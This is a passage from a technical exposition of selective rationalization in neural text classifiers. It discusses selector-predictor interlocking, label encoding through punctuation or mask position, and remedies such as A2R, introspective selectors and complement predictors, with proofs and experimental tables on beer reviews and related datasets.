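The best payoff is −1, in the top-left cell. But suppose a poor start has led the selector to keep sentence 2 and the predictor to fit it. If only the selector switches, the payoff falls from −2 to −10, because the predictor has not learned to use sentence 1. If only the predictor switches, the payoff falls to −20. Neither network can improve the payoff by changing alone, so the bottom-right cell is also a Nash equilibrium.

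With the same numbers, training can easily end there. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector keeps sentence 1. A predictor that fits sentence 1 has an average loss of $20 - 19\pi$, and one that fits sentence 2 has an average loss of $2 + 8\pi$. If the selector starts at random, with $\pi = 0.5$, these losses are 10.5 and 6, so the predictor does better by fitting sentence 2. The selector can then lower the loss by reducing $\pi$, and the pair ends at a loss of 2. With these losses, the selector has to start above $\pi = 2/3$ for training to reach the better solution.

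### Why the objective is concave

If the predictor always makes its best response, the loss in this game is the lower of two straight lines:

$$L^*(\pi) = \min(20 - 19\pi,\ 2 + 8\pi).$$

The objective rises from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to about 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, then falls to 1 at $\pi = 1$. It is concave, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its graph never lies above the graph. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of sentences and any predictor.

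Let $\pi_i(X)$ be the probability of keeping sentence $i$ of text $X$, and let $Z_i$ be the rationale that contains only that sentence. For a predictor $f$ with parameters $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\pi, \theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \pi_i(X)\,\ell\big(Y, f(Z_i;\theta)\big)\Big].$$

If $\theta$ is fixed, each term is a probability times a number, so the loss is linear in $\pi$. Now define $L^*(\pi)$ as the lowest loss that any $\theta$ can reach for a given $\pi$. Take two selection rules $\pi^a$ and $\pi^b$, mix them with weights $c$ and $1-c$, and let $\theta_c$ be the best predictor for the mixture. Then

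$$L^*\big(c\,\pi^a + (1-c)\,\pi^b\big) = c\,L(\pi^a, \theta_c) + (1-c)\,L(\pi^b, \theta_c) \geq c\,L^*(\pi^a) + (1-c)\,L^*(\pi^b).$$

The equality follows from linearity. The inequality holds because $\theta_c$, which has to handle a mixture of selections, cannot do better on either rule than the predictor trained specially for that rule.

The local minima of a concave function lie at the corners of its domain, where the selector makes a definite choice for every text. There can be many corners, and a small step away from a poor one can raise the loss even when another corner has a much lower loss.

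The proof applies to the probabilities of whole masks. If a selector decides each word independently, a mask's probability is a product of word probabilities, so for a given text the loss is linear in each word's probability only when the others are held fixed. The concavity then holds for each word's probability separately.

Some deterministic selection rules encode the label in the position of the sentence they select. For example, a rule could keep sentence 1 in positive texts and sentence 2 in negative ones. Its loss is zero if the predictor can tell which position the sentence came from. A method that helps training escape a poor deterministic rule may therefore lead it to one of these encodings.

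### Signs of interlocking in ordinary training

In the game, a poor start causes the problem. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, looked for the same pattern in a standard RNP model that selected about 20% of each beer review. They compared the words the selector chose before and after each update. After about 100 passes through the data, consecutive selections differed by only about 4%, or roughly two words in a 256-word review. From then on, the rationales and validation accuracy stopped improving, while training accuracy kept rising. By then the predictor was fitting a very narrow set of selections.

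They also gave the trained predictor the passages that people had highlighted in hotel reviews. In some cases it was less accurate on these than on the selector's choices. Interlocking would produce this result, since a predictor performs badly on good evidence that it has rarely received. But a predictor that had learned a code would also do badly on human rationales, so either fault could explain the result.

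When Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained RNP to predict aroma or palate ratings, it selected sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of reviews during the first seven training passes. For palate, it also selected sentences about aroma in more than 20% of reviews during the first six. These sentences are evidence for the target rating because ratings of different aspects correlate. The two networks can therefore interlock on weak evidence that comes from a shortcut in the data.

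### Tying the selection to soft attention

One remedy is A2R, short for "attention-to-rationale". The selector gives every sentence or word a weight, and the weights sum to one. A2R uses these weights in two predictors. An attention-based predictor receives the whole text, with each part scaled by its weight. A rationale-based predictor receives only the parts with the largest weights, up to a preset sparsity. After training, the model keeps only the rationale-based predictor, so the final prediction is still computed from the selected text alone.

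The attention-based predictor helps because even a neglected sentence usually has some weight, so the predictor can start learning from it before the selector favours it. Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the attention loss is convex in the weights, so it has no poor local minima. The drawback is that its minimum usually splits the weight between several sentences, since the predictor gains information from each. In their two-sentence example, the less informative sentence even receives the larger weight.

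A2R therefore adds a penalty on the difference between the two predictors' outputs:

$$\text{selector and attention-based predictor:}\quad \min\ L_a + \lambda L_{JS}$$

$$\text{rationale-based predictor:}\quad \min\ L_r + \lambda L_{JS}$$

Here $L_a$ and $L_r$ are the two prediction losses, and $L_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two predicted distributions agree. With $\lambda = 0$, the selector is trained on the attention loss alone. A larger $\lambda$ more heavily penalizes weights that work for attention but give a poor rationale. Yu, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and report reasonable results from 0.1 to 2. Raising $\lambda$ gradually from 0 gave slightly worse results in almost every setting.

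The conditions in the convexity proof are hard to check for a real network. A second proof instead assumes a predictor of unlimited capacity and word vectors that all point in different directions. But such a predictor could recover every word from any set of positive weights, so its loss would be the same whichever positive weights the selector chose. This constant loss is convex, but it doesn't train the selector to favor one sentence over another.

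A2R doesn't prevent encoding either. If the rationale-based predictor can infer the correct label from a code, and the attention-based predictor can infer it from the full text, all three loss terms are close to zero.

### Forcing the model into the trap

Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested A2R by creating interlocking on purpose. In the Beer-Skewed experiment, they first trained the predictor on only the opening sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, then began joint training. That sentence is usually about appearance, and it contains the correct rationale for aroma in 0.5% of the annotated reviews and for palate in 0.2%.

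In the Beer-Biased experiment, the opening sentence began with an added comma or full stop. The choice of mark agreed with the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time, so it was an easy clue but a weaker one than the correct sentence.

| Setting | RNP: F1 | RNP: opening sentence selected (%) | A2R: F1 | A2R: opening sentence selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, aroma, 10 passes | 61.5 | 14.5 | 69.2 | 10.4 |
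| Skewed, aroma, 15 passes | 49.3 | 31.2 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
| Skewed, aroma, 20 passes | 11.0 | 80.5 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Skewed, palate, 10 passes | 5.5 | 63.9 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Skewed, palate, 15 passes | 1.3 | 83.1 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
| Skewed, palate, 20 passes | 0.6 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 97.0 |
| Biased, aroma, 70% | 63.4 | 12.6 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Biased, aroma, 75% | 52.3 | 25.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Biased, aroma, 80% | 3.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
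| Biased, palate, 70% | 47.3 | 24.3 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Biased, palate, 75% | 0.6 | 100.0 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
| Biased, palate, 80% | 0.6 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

In the biased setting, RNP's F1 on aroma dropped from 52.3 to 3.4 when the punctuation became five percentage points more reliable. The reviews used for these scores had no added punctuation, yet RNP still selected the opening sentence in 99.9% of them. Its accuracy in that setting was 83.3%, close to A2R's 85.8%, so the failure was hard to detect from accuracy alone.

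A2R avoids interlocking in most settings, but not all. After 15 passes on palate it still selects the opening sentence in more than half the reviews, and after 20 passes it fails as completely as RNP. To find out why, Yu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 20-pass setting with $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the selector with pure soft attention. This version selected the opening sentence 97.3% of the time and had an F1 of 2.2, although in theory it should not interlock. They suggest that the predictor's gradients had saturated, becoming too small for training to change it much.

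The accuracy figures support this kind of explanation. In the failed setting, RNP reached 75.6% and A2R 76.7%. Liu, Niu and colleagues list a palate validation set of the same size (8,740 reviews) that is 77% positive, so both models did about as well as one that always predicts "positive". Part of the cause may be that A2R's two predictors share a recurrent network, which could let damage from the first stage of training reach both.

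With ordinary training on beer reviews, the gains were smaller. On the two aspects where RNP had selected the wrong sentences early in training, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 (aroma) and from 51.0 to 58.0 (palate), while the model with a complement predictor stayed close to RNP. On appearance, where RNP had shown no severe interlocking, A2R scored 72.9 and RNP 72.8.

### How a selector creates its own correlations

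Interlocking can keep a poor selection in place, but it doesn't explain why a full stop would come to help predict the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues argue that the selector's uneven choices can link a trivial word to the label, and that training can then strengthen the link.

In a small example, half the reviews are positive, and an untrained selector happens to keep the full stop in 52% of positive reviews and 48% of negative ones, and the comma in the rest. The predictor learns to give a review a 0.52 probability of being positive when the selector keeps the full stop, and 0.48 when it keeps the comma. In a positive review, the loss is then 0.654 nats for the full stop and 0.734 for the comma, and in a negative review the two figures are reversed. The selector can therefore lower the loss by keeping more full stops in positive reviews and more commas in negative ones, to the extent that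 it can tell them apart. Once the split reaches 60 to 40, the difference between the two losses has grown from 0.08 to 0.41 nats, so the incentive is about five times as strong.

Liu, Niu and colleagues support this account with their random-selection experiment, in which the predictor trained on fragments reached about 95% training accuracy and the full-text predictor about 58%.

Ordinary memorisation explains the result better. A truly random selection cannot encode the label, as Puli and colleagues define encoding, because the choice of mask adds no information about the label beyond what the selected words provide. The selector in this experiment did receive the text, so its choices could have depended on the label by accident, but the poor validation accuracy counts against a consistent code. In the same experiment on the other two beer aspects, Liu, Niu and colleagues themselves observe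 that only true sentiment generalises to validation reviews.

Memorising the training set would not have been difficult. The 30,338 aroma reviews average 144 words, so a typical fragment has about 14 words, and few reviews would share one. A recurrent network of the size used in the experiments has more than 100,000 adjustable weights, or at least three for each review.

The 58% figure is also hard to interpret because the full-text predictor had never trained on scattered words. It may have missed sentiment that a predictor trained on fragments would have found. The fragment-trained predictor's accuracy on new reviews better measures how much information about sentiment the fragments contain.

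In a related experiment in *Exploring Practical Gaps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues drew a new set of random selections for each of 300 passes through the appearance reviews, which makes memorisation harder. They then froze the predictor and trained a selector against it. The resulting model did not work at all. They blame the amount of noise, since about 82% of the words in an average review lie outside the human rationale. The failure also fits the memorisation account, because a predictor cannot rely on remembering fragments that keep changing. But the two experiments used different data and procedures, so they are not a controlled comparison. Training on the original fragments with shuffled labels would test the memorisation account more directly. If training accuracy stayed near 95%, the predictor would have to be memorising.

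The doubt about this experiment doesn't apply to the feedback process, which needs a selector that is rewarded for correct predictions. Liu, Niu and colleagues have more relevant evidence for that case. They found that a third network could often make the predictor in a trained RNP model give the wrong label by choosing which words of a review to show it.

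## Showing the selector the predicted label

The selector in RNP has to learn two tasks from a single reward. It must find words that bear on the label and, when those words conflict, work out which label is right. Suppose a reviewer admires a beer's colour, complains that it has no head, and gives its appearance a low rating. The predictor would get the label right if the selector kept "no head" but not if it kept the colour phrase. The selector can choose reliably only if it has in effect already classified the review, and it has to learn to do that from the noisy feedback of a predictor that is still learning too.

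*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* separates label prediction from rationale selection. Yu, Chang and colleagues call their method introspective extraction. An ordinary classifier reads the full text and predicts a label, and the selector then receives both the text and that label.

### A classifier in front of the selector

The method has two steps:

$$\tilde y(X) = \arg\max_y\ \tilde p(Y=y \mid X), \qquad M = g\big(X, \tilde y(X)\big).$$

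In the first step, $\tilde p$ is a classifier trained beforehand on full texts, and $\tilde y(X)$ is the label to which it assigns the highest probability. In the second, the selector $g$ uses the text and this label to produce the mask $M$. The predictor still receives only $M \odot X$. Because the selector uses the predicted label instead of the true one, the model can also handle unlabeled reviews. If the classifier is wrong, the selector receives the wrong label.

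All the networks are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and update a vector, the hidden state, at each word. As it reads, the selector marks each word as kept or dropped. In the introspective version, the selector's starting hidden state is a learned vector that represents the predicted label. With two classes there are two starting states, so the model amounts to two selectors that share all their other weights.

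The classifier predicts the label from the text, so the selector's choices still depend on the text alone. A flexible enough RNP selector could therefore learn any selection rule that an introspective selector can, though the extra input changes which rules are easy to learn.

### Why encoding becomes easier

An RNP selector has to learn to classify reviews well before it can encode the label well, but an introspective selector starts with a good classifier. The introspective selector can then ignore the review's content and use the punctuation code, selecting one mark for each starting vector. On the beer reviews, a full-text classifier was right 87.59% of the time. If its errors are spread evenly over two balanced classes, this code gives a loss of 0.375 nats. Without the code, selecting a phrase that agrees with the label 80% of the time gives a higher loss of 0.500 nats.

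Training should also produce such a code sooner, because an introspective selector can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones starting with the first update. Yu, Chang and colleagues say that their design makes degeneration worse, and they consider a complement predictor critical to the design.

Puli and colleagues describe "prediction-based encoding", a simple rule for encoding a known label in sensible words. If the full input makes a positive label more likely, the rule selects the feature that most favours a positive label. Otherwise it selects the feature that most favours a negative label. In the review of the beer with the fine colour and no head, the rule would select the colour if the classifier predicted a positive label and the missing head if it predicted a negative one. Both phrases are real evidence, but the choice between them reveals a prediction that may rest on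 other parts of the review.

Selecting for a known label can also hide how uncertain a prediction is. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that features highlighted for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. In their example, a model estimates a patient's risk of death at 52%, and a clinician who reads only the highlighted notes misses the findings that point the other way. An introspective selector can mislead in the same way, and it receives the same label whether the classifier's probability was 52% or 99%.

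### The introspective selector on its own

Yu, Chang and colleagues tested the introspective selector without complement control on the appearance ratings of full beer reviews. The table gives percentages, for comparison with the full-text accuracy of 87.59%.

| Selection | Accuracy, 10% of words | Precision, 10% of words | Accuracy, 20% of words | Recall, 20% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.70 | 17.75 | 72.31 | 19.84 |
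| RNP | 82.05 | 86.14 | 83.88 | 79.98 |
| Introspective selector | 87.10 | 68.37 | 87.50 | 59.63 |

At 10%, RNP makes about 45% more errors than the full-text classifier, and the introspective model makes only 4% more. But the share of selected words that lie outside the annotated text has risen from 14% to 32%. A selector that relied on the meaning of its words would probably lose accuracy as it chose more off-topic words. One innocent explanation is that remarks about smell or taste may also help predict the appearance rating.

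That explanation doesn't apply to the single-aspect reviews, which contain only the passage on appearance. In these reviews, the rationales averaged eight words in four pieces. Yu, Chang and colleagues also trained a separate predictor on the complement, without letting it influence the selector. They ran the same test on a 19-class task, naming the relation between two marked words in a sentence.

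| Accuracy (%) | Beer: rationale | Beer: complement | Relations: rationale | Relations: complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text selected | 87.1 | 51.3 | 77.8 | 4.9 |
| Random words | 74.3 | 83.1 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| RNP | 81.4 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 36.8 |
| Introspective selector | 87.0 | 85.8 | 75.2 | 56.6 |

On the beer reviews, the complement predictor was more accurate when the introspective rationale was removed (85.8%) than when random words were removed (83.1%). Yet the rationale alone predicted the label almost as well as the full text. This is the pattern to expect if the selector and main predictor share a code in which the choice of words signals the label.

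The complement's accuracy could also come from the gaps left where the selector took words. A predictor trained on the complement could learn to infer the label from the pattern of these gaps. In that case too, the mask would be passing on the label.

The pattern is milder in the relation task, where the rationale gains 1.7 points and the complement gains almost 20. This may be because nineteen classes need a more elaborate code than two.

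In the swamp-water review, the introspective model selected "no" twice and the fragment ". looks", stopping just before "pretty gross".

### Deciding first and selecting afterwards

A more basic objection is that the classifier predicts the label before the selector chooses the rationale, so the rationale may justify a prediction made on other grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg develop this argument against ordinary selectors in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They say people understand highlighted text either as a summary, which someone made first and then based a decision on, or as evidence, which someone picked out afterwards to support a decision. RNP's selector is trained on the final task, so it may reach its own decision before selecting, even though RNP appears to offer summaries. If it does, the process becomes what they call "predict-select-predict",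 with the first prediction hidden. An introspective model follows the same sequence but makes the first prediction explicit.

Its rationales therefore cannot be summaries in this sense. They may not be good evidence either. The predictor was trained on the selector's choices, so it may agree with them only because it has learned a code.

In one of their examples, a movie review mentions the history of Iran, and its writer is disappointed only that the film is so short. The model wrongly classifies the review as negative because "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, and changing the word to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. But its selector was trained on highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country as the reason, so it selects "disappointed" instead. To the reader, this looks like an innocent misreading of one word, with no sign of the bias behind it.

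Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether masks carry information about a model's decisions by training a recurrent network to predict the decision from the mask's zeros and ones, without the words. One of the models they tested was FRESH, which trains its selector and predictor separately, one after the other.

| Decisions guessed from the mask alone (%) | Chance | RNP | Bastings and colleagues' model | FRESH |
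|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (movie sentences) | 50.0 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| IMDB (movie reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| AG News (news topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | – | 58.4 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 33.3 | 33.5 | – | 38.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 5.0 | – | 9.5 | 11.1 |

They claim only that nothing prevents the predictors from using this signal, not that the predictors did use it. The FRESH column is a reason for caution, because its selector gets no reward for helping the predictor, yet its masks also beat chance on every dataset. Some of the signal may simply reflect where the evidence is, for example if negative reviews tend to put the verdict in a different place. A model that gives some labels more often than others would also beat a baseline of uniform guessing. RNP's 15-point lead over FRESH on IMDB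 is the most suspicious figure.

In a second test, they guessed the decision from ten simple counts, such as the numbers of commas, full stops and capital letters. On IMDB, counts from RNP's selected text gave 57.8% accuracy, compared with 51.2% for counts from the full review. The selection made punctuation and length more informative about the decision than they were in the original text.

### Small edits to the text

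In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) construct an example of this failure by hand. A classifier first reads the whole text. A selector then signals the classifier's answer by keeping either the first word or the first two, and a second classifier learns to recover the answer from the selection. In another version, the selector instead keeps the three most positive or the three most negative words. These rationales look reasonable, but the decision still comes from the first, opaque classifier.

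Finally, they point out that one could train a single neural selector to imitate both the first classifier and the selection rule, and the finished model would look like an ordinary RNP. They conclude that a rationale explains a prediction only if people understand how the selector chose it. They think demanding more complete rationales wouldn't be enough, because a selector could show all the evidence and include the cue as well.

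The experiments test how well people can understand two real selectors. Both models classified single sentences from movie reviews into five grades of sentiment. One followed Lei and colleagues (43.3% accuracy, 23.1% of words selected) and the other followed Bastings and colleagues (47.3% accuracy, 24.9% of words selected). A program replaced one noun, verb or adjective with a near-synonym, such as "author" for "writer". People who checked 100 of the edits judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that in all 91 the original rationale was still adequate.

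Zheng and colleagues kept only the edits that did not change the model's prediction. Even so, the rationale changed in 22.6% of cases for the first model and 33.5% for the second. In the second model, about 70% of these rationale changes affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

In a user study, graduate students with machine-learning experience saw ten examples of a model's selections before and after an edit. They then tried to tell real pairs of selections from mismatched ones and got 45 of 80 right. Zheng and colleagues call this basically random guessing. But with only 80 answers, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45% to 67%, so the students may have had a modest understanding of the selector.

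The edits show that words outside the rationale influence what the selector keeps. Encoding also requires the selector's choice to carry information about the label, and edits that leave the prediction unchanged can't show whether it does. A selector with two equally good clues might switch between them for no important reason. Some edits were ungrammatical, such as "have" for "has", which could have affected the selector's choices. Neither model had an introspective selector, so the experiments don't measure the effect of showing the selector the predicted label.

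### Two opposite remedies

Both papers object to a hidden decision in the selector, but they recommend opposite solutions. Zheng and colleagues want selection to come first, with the selector as an "unbiased evidence collector" that gathers everything relevant and leaves the decision to the predictor. Jacovi and Goldberg think a selector could be a true summariser only if it had no access to the final task, and they know of no such model. They prefer to make the prediction first and then check the rationale against it.

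In their "predict-select-verify" procedure, the predictor labels the full text, the selector finds a highlight, and the same predictor must then give the same label from the highlight alone. The predictor is trained on randomly highlighted text, not on the selector's choices, so the two cannot develop a shared code during training. Zheng and colleagues object that heavily masked sentences are unlike normal text and may produce arbitrary predictions, although training on random highlights should reduce that problem.

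The check is also sometimes easy to pass. A predictor given only a full stop still has to output some label, and for texts with that label, the full stop would count as verified evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that many uninformative highlights could pass, so they compare the predicted class with an alternative. In one example, a model labelled a business story about a fault in Siemens phones as science and technology. Without the headline, the model would have predicted business, and any one of three words from the headline was enough to change its prediction.

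*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) presents a predict-first model that learns its rationales. A single network classifies the full text and scores every word for each class. It then classifies a version of the text in which the low-scoring words have faded out, and training adjusts the scores according to the result. The network is not trained to classify these faded texts, so it cannot learn a code from them.

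On movie reviews, their model had a classification F1 of 0.975, compared with 0.930 for an RNP-style two-network model. Removing its top-ranked words lowered the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.85, compared with 0.21 for the RNP-style model. The second comparison is less direct, because each method was scored with its own classifier. Because their model predicts from the full text, it also lacks RNP's guarantee that unselected words cannot enter the final calculation.

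### Whether an ordinary selector is any better

Replacing the introspective selector with an ordinary one would not answer the objection. An RNP selector also reads the whole text, and its reward encourages it to work out the label. The imitation argument of Zheng and colleagues shows that it could do everything an introspective selector does, but without a separate classifier that someone could inspect. This also seems to happen in practice. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its rationale network degenerated in most cases, usually by signalling the class through the position of the selected sentence. The paper says that such a model in effect decides from the entire document.

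The reply is less convincing for the beer results. Both selectors can encode the label, but the introspective selector lost 18 points of precision and RNP's did not, so supplying the label made a poor selection more likely in that experiment.

Giving the selector an explicit label allows a direct test that an RNP model doesn't. An engineer can keep the review fixed, give the selector the opposite label, and check whether the prediction reverses. A reversal could be legitimate for a review with both praise and complaints, since the text contains evidence for each side. If the prediction also reverses for reviews that contain only complaints, the predictor is getting its answer from the label given to the selector.

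## Penalising evidence left outside the rationale

A selector that signals the label through punctuation leaves the real evidence in the rest of the text. On the single-aspect beer reviews, a separate predictor got 85.8% of the labels right using only the words that the introspective selector had left out of its rationale. The second remedy in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* penalises the selector for leaving evidence behind. A third network, the complement predictor, learns to predict the label from the words outside the rationale, and the selector learns to choose rationales that make this prediction fail.

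The goal is comprehensiveness, which Yu, Chang and colleagues define as a gap in uncertainty:

$$H(Y \mid Z^c) \geq H(Y \mid Z) + h, \qquad Z^c = (1-M)\odot X.$$

Here $Z^c$ is the complement and $h$ is a margin that the designer sets. If $h$ is positive, a rationale made only of irrelevant words cannot meet this condition, because the complement still contains all the evidence. The complement therefore predicts the label as well as the full text does, and no rationale can do better than the full text.

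The condition also pushes the selector to find all the evidence, which RNP's own loss does only weakly. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues measured how quickly the push from RNP's loss weakens as a rationale improves. They replaced some of the words in human rationales with random words from the same text. Once more than 60% of the words came from the human rationale, adding more of them lowered the loss and raised the accuracy more slowly.

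In the food review where either of two clauses settles the label, removing one clause leaves the complement predictor with the other, so its loss stays at 0. Removing both raises the loss to 0.693 nats if the two labels are equally common. The penalty therefore has the most effect on the last piece of evidence, where RNP's loss has the least.

### Three networks and their losses

The main predictor and the complement predictor each minimise their own cross-entropy:

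$$L_p = \min_{\hat p}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p(Y \mid Z)\big], \qquad L_c = \min_{\hat p^c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat p^c(Y \mid Z^c)\big].$$

The selector minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L_p + \lambda_g L_g + \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_k L_k,$$

$$L_g = \max(L_p - L_c + h,\ 0),$$

$$L_s = \max\Big(\sum_i m_i - s,\ 0\Big), \qquad L_k = \max\Big(\sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}| - c,\ 0\Big).$$

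The model differs from RNP only in the term $L_g$, a hinge loss that is zero when the complement's loss exceeds the rationale's loss by at least $h$ and otherwise equals the shortfall. The last two terms limit the rationale to $s$ words and $c$ switches between selected and unselected text.

These formulas correct three errors in the published paper. The paper puts a minus sign in front of both cross-entropies, which would train the predictors to be as wrong as possible. It also uses the symbol $L_c$ for both the complement's loss and the continuity penalty. Finally, it applies the limit $c$ to each pair of neighbouring words separately. Two mask entries never differ by more than 1, so the penalty would always be zero for any limit of 1 or more.

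*A Game-Theoretic and Introspective Framework for Interpreting Neural Predictions* (2019), an unfinished early draft, gives the order of training. Both predictors first take a step that lowers their own losses while the selector is fixed. The selector then takes a step that lowers the combined loss while the predictors are fixed. The selector cooperates with the main predictor, as in RNP, but competes with the complement predictor.

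The selector learns by policy gradient, and Yu, Chang and colleagues replace the two prediction losses in its reward with accuracies, because an accuracy cannot grow without limit. The hinge then becomes

$$\max(A_c - A_p + h,\ 0),$$

where $A_p$ and $A_c$ are the accuracies on the rationale and the complement. The margin is now a difference in accuracy. On a balanced two-class task, a complement predictor that guesses is right half the time, so no selector can keep the gap much above 50 points.

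The penalty depends on how good the complement predictor is. If the predictor has not been trained enough to recognise the evidence in the complement, its loss is high and the hinge falls to zero, even though the selector has left that evidence out of the rationale.

### The punctuation code under the penalty

In the earlier example with "lovely" and "awful", the hinge can distinguish the sentiment word from the punctuation code, which RNP's objective could not do. The third row of the table assumes that the selector may keep two items.

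| Selection | $L_p$ | $L_c$ | Penalty $L_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop if positive, comma if negative | 0 | 0 | $h$ |
| Sentiment word | 0 | 0.693 | $\max(h - 0.693,\ 0)$ |
| Sentiment word, plus the same punctuation code | 0 | 0 | $h$ |

The punctuation code leaves the sentiment word in the complement, so the complement predictor is always right and the penalty is $h$. Selecting the sentiment word instead leaves only a full stop and a comma, which every review contains. The penalty is then zero if $h$ is at most 0.693. With $h = 1$, it would be 0.307, compared with 1 for the code.

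The penalty also applies when the selector adds a code to real evidence. If it includes the full stop in positive rationales and the comma in negative ones, the comma is left in the complement of a positive review and the full stop in that of a negative review. The complement predictor can then infer the label from the mark that remains.

A partial code incurs an even larger penalty. With the earlier 70/30 split, the main predictor's loss is 0.611 and the complement predictor's is 0, so the penalty is $0.611 + h$.

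The distinction disappears if there is more evidence than the selector may keep. Suppose each review contains two sentiment words that agree, but the rationale can hold only one item. Selecting either sentiment word leaves the other outside, so a rationale containing a sentiment word has the same penalty as the punctuation code. The two then score equally under the objective, as they did without the complement predictor.

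### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

To support the design, Yu, Chang and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that any selection rule satisfying sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness is a global optimum of the selector's objective. Compactness means that the rationale stays within the limits $s$ and $c$.

The proof treats each term separately. The best possible predictors have losses of $L_p = H(Y \mid Z)$ and $L_c = H(Y \mid Z^c)$. The first is at least $H(Y \mid X)$, with equality exactly when the rationale is sufficient. The hinge is zero exactly when the rationale is comprehensive, and the other two terms are zero exactly when it is compact. A rule that meets all three conditions therefore minimises every term. If such a rule exists and all the weights are positive, every global optimum must meet the conditions, because violating any of them would raise the total.

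The theorem doesn't guarantee that a qualifying rule exists. Repeated evidence can rule one out, as in the example with two sentiment words. So can noise in the labels. The complement's uncertainty cannot exceed $H(Y)$ and the rationale's cannot fall below $H(Y \mid X)$, so no rule can qualify unless

$$h \leq H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

If the loss of 0.375 nats estimated earlier for the beer reviews were the lowest achievable, $h$ could be at most 0.318. With a larger margin, or with evidence that doesn't fit within the length limit, the optimum is a compromise that depends on the weights. The theorem doesn't determine which condition the selector would fail to meet.

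The proof also assumes that both predictors are optimal and that the selector reaches the global optimum. Neither is certain when three networks are learning at once, and adding an opponent doesn't remove the interlocking between the selector and the main predictor. The theorem is about cross-entropies, but the training reward uses accuracies. The theorem does cover the introspective selector, since that selector's label input is computed from the text.

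Even a rule that satisfies every assumption can encode the label. In the example that Puli and colleagues built from three coin flips, the selector uses $c$ to decide whether to show $a$ or $b$, but never shows $c$. The main predictor's loss is 0.325 nats, as low as with all three features, because the position of the selected feature reveals $c$. The complement contains $c$ and the feature that doesn't matter, which together carry no information about the label, so a predictor given the complement has a loss of 0.693 nats.

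The gap is 0.368 nats, the largest that any rule could achieve on this task. The selection is therefore sufficient, comprehensive and as short as a useful selection can be. It still encodes the label, because the selector used $c$ but left it out of the selection. Yu, Chang and colleagues wouldn't call this degeneration, since $a$ and $b$ are real evidence. Comprehensiveness rules out codes made entirely of irrelevant words, but the selector's choice of a relevant word can still depend on information that the selection leaves out.

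### What the gaps reveal

The complement has zeros where the selected words were. Anyone who has the complement can therefore reconstruct the mask, which means that

$$H(Y \mid Z^c) \leq H(Y \mid M).$$

If the mask alone reveals the label, its complement does too, so a position code that helps the main predictor also helps its opponent.

This also means that some selections look like codes when they aren't. Suppose "lovely" is always the first word of a positive review and "awful" is always the last word of a negative one. A selector that keeps only the sentiment word isn't encoding anything. But the complement then has a gap at the start of each positive review and at the end of each negative one, so the complement predictor can always get the label right from the gap's position, and the penalty is $h$.

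One alternative is to delete the selected words and close the gaps. In this example, the complement would then be the same full stop and comma in every review, so its loss would be 0.693 and the honest selection would incur no penalty for $h$ up to 0.693. The plain punctuation code would still incur a penalty of $h$, because the complement would still contain the sentiment word.

Deleting the rationale from the complement, instead of replacing it with blanks, can leave a code undetected. Suppose every review ends in three dots, and the selector keeps the sentiment word plus the first dot in positive reviews and the third dot in negative ones. Blanks would show which dot is missing, but deletion leaves two identical dots in either case. The selector can then signal the label undetected, as long as the main predictor still receives the positions. The code is redundant here because the rationale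 also contains real evidence, so missing it matters less than it might seem.

### An independent version for personal attacks

In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) had already built a complement predictor for a different purpose, highlighting personal attacks in comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. They had also run into the problem with gaps. Yu, Chang and colleagues learned of this work later and added a note to their paper acknowledging it as independent.

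The penalty was meant to make rationales complete. RNP's objective favours the shortest rationale that is enough to predict the label, and one insult is enough. If a site removes a comment and highlights only one of its insults, the writer may conclude that the others were acceptable.

In this task, a good selector highlights any attacks in a comment, and little or nothing if there are none. The complement predictor could then detect an attack just from the gaps where words were removed. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues sort each training batch by how abusive the comments are, then give about half of them the mask of the comment at the opposite end of the order. For example, the most abusive comment may get the mask of the least abusive one, and vice versa. The gaps no longer correlate with the label, so the complement predictor has to use the remaining words. It sometimes receives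 words that the correct mask would have hidden, which may slow its training, but each comment keeps its true label.

Their penalty also differs from the hinge:

$$\lambda_3\,\big[f_c(Z^c) - f_c(0)\big]^2,$$

where $f_c(Z^c)$ is the complement predictor's output for the complement and $f_c(0)$ is its output when every word is hidden. The selector has to bring the two together. There is no margin at which the pressure stops, and the main predictor's loss doesn't enter the term.

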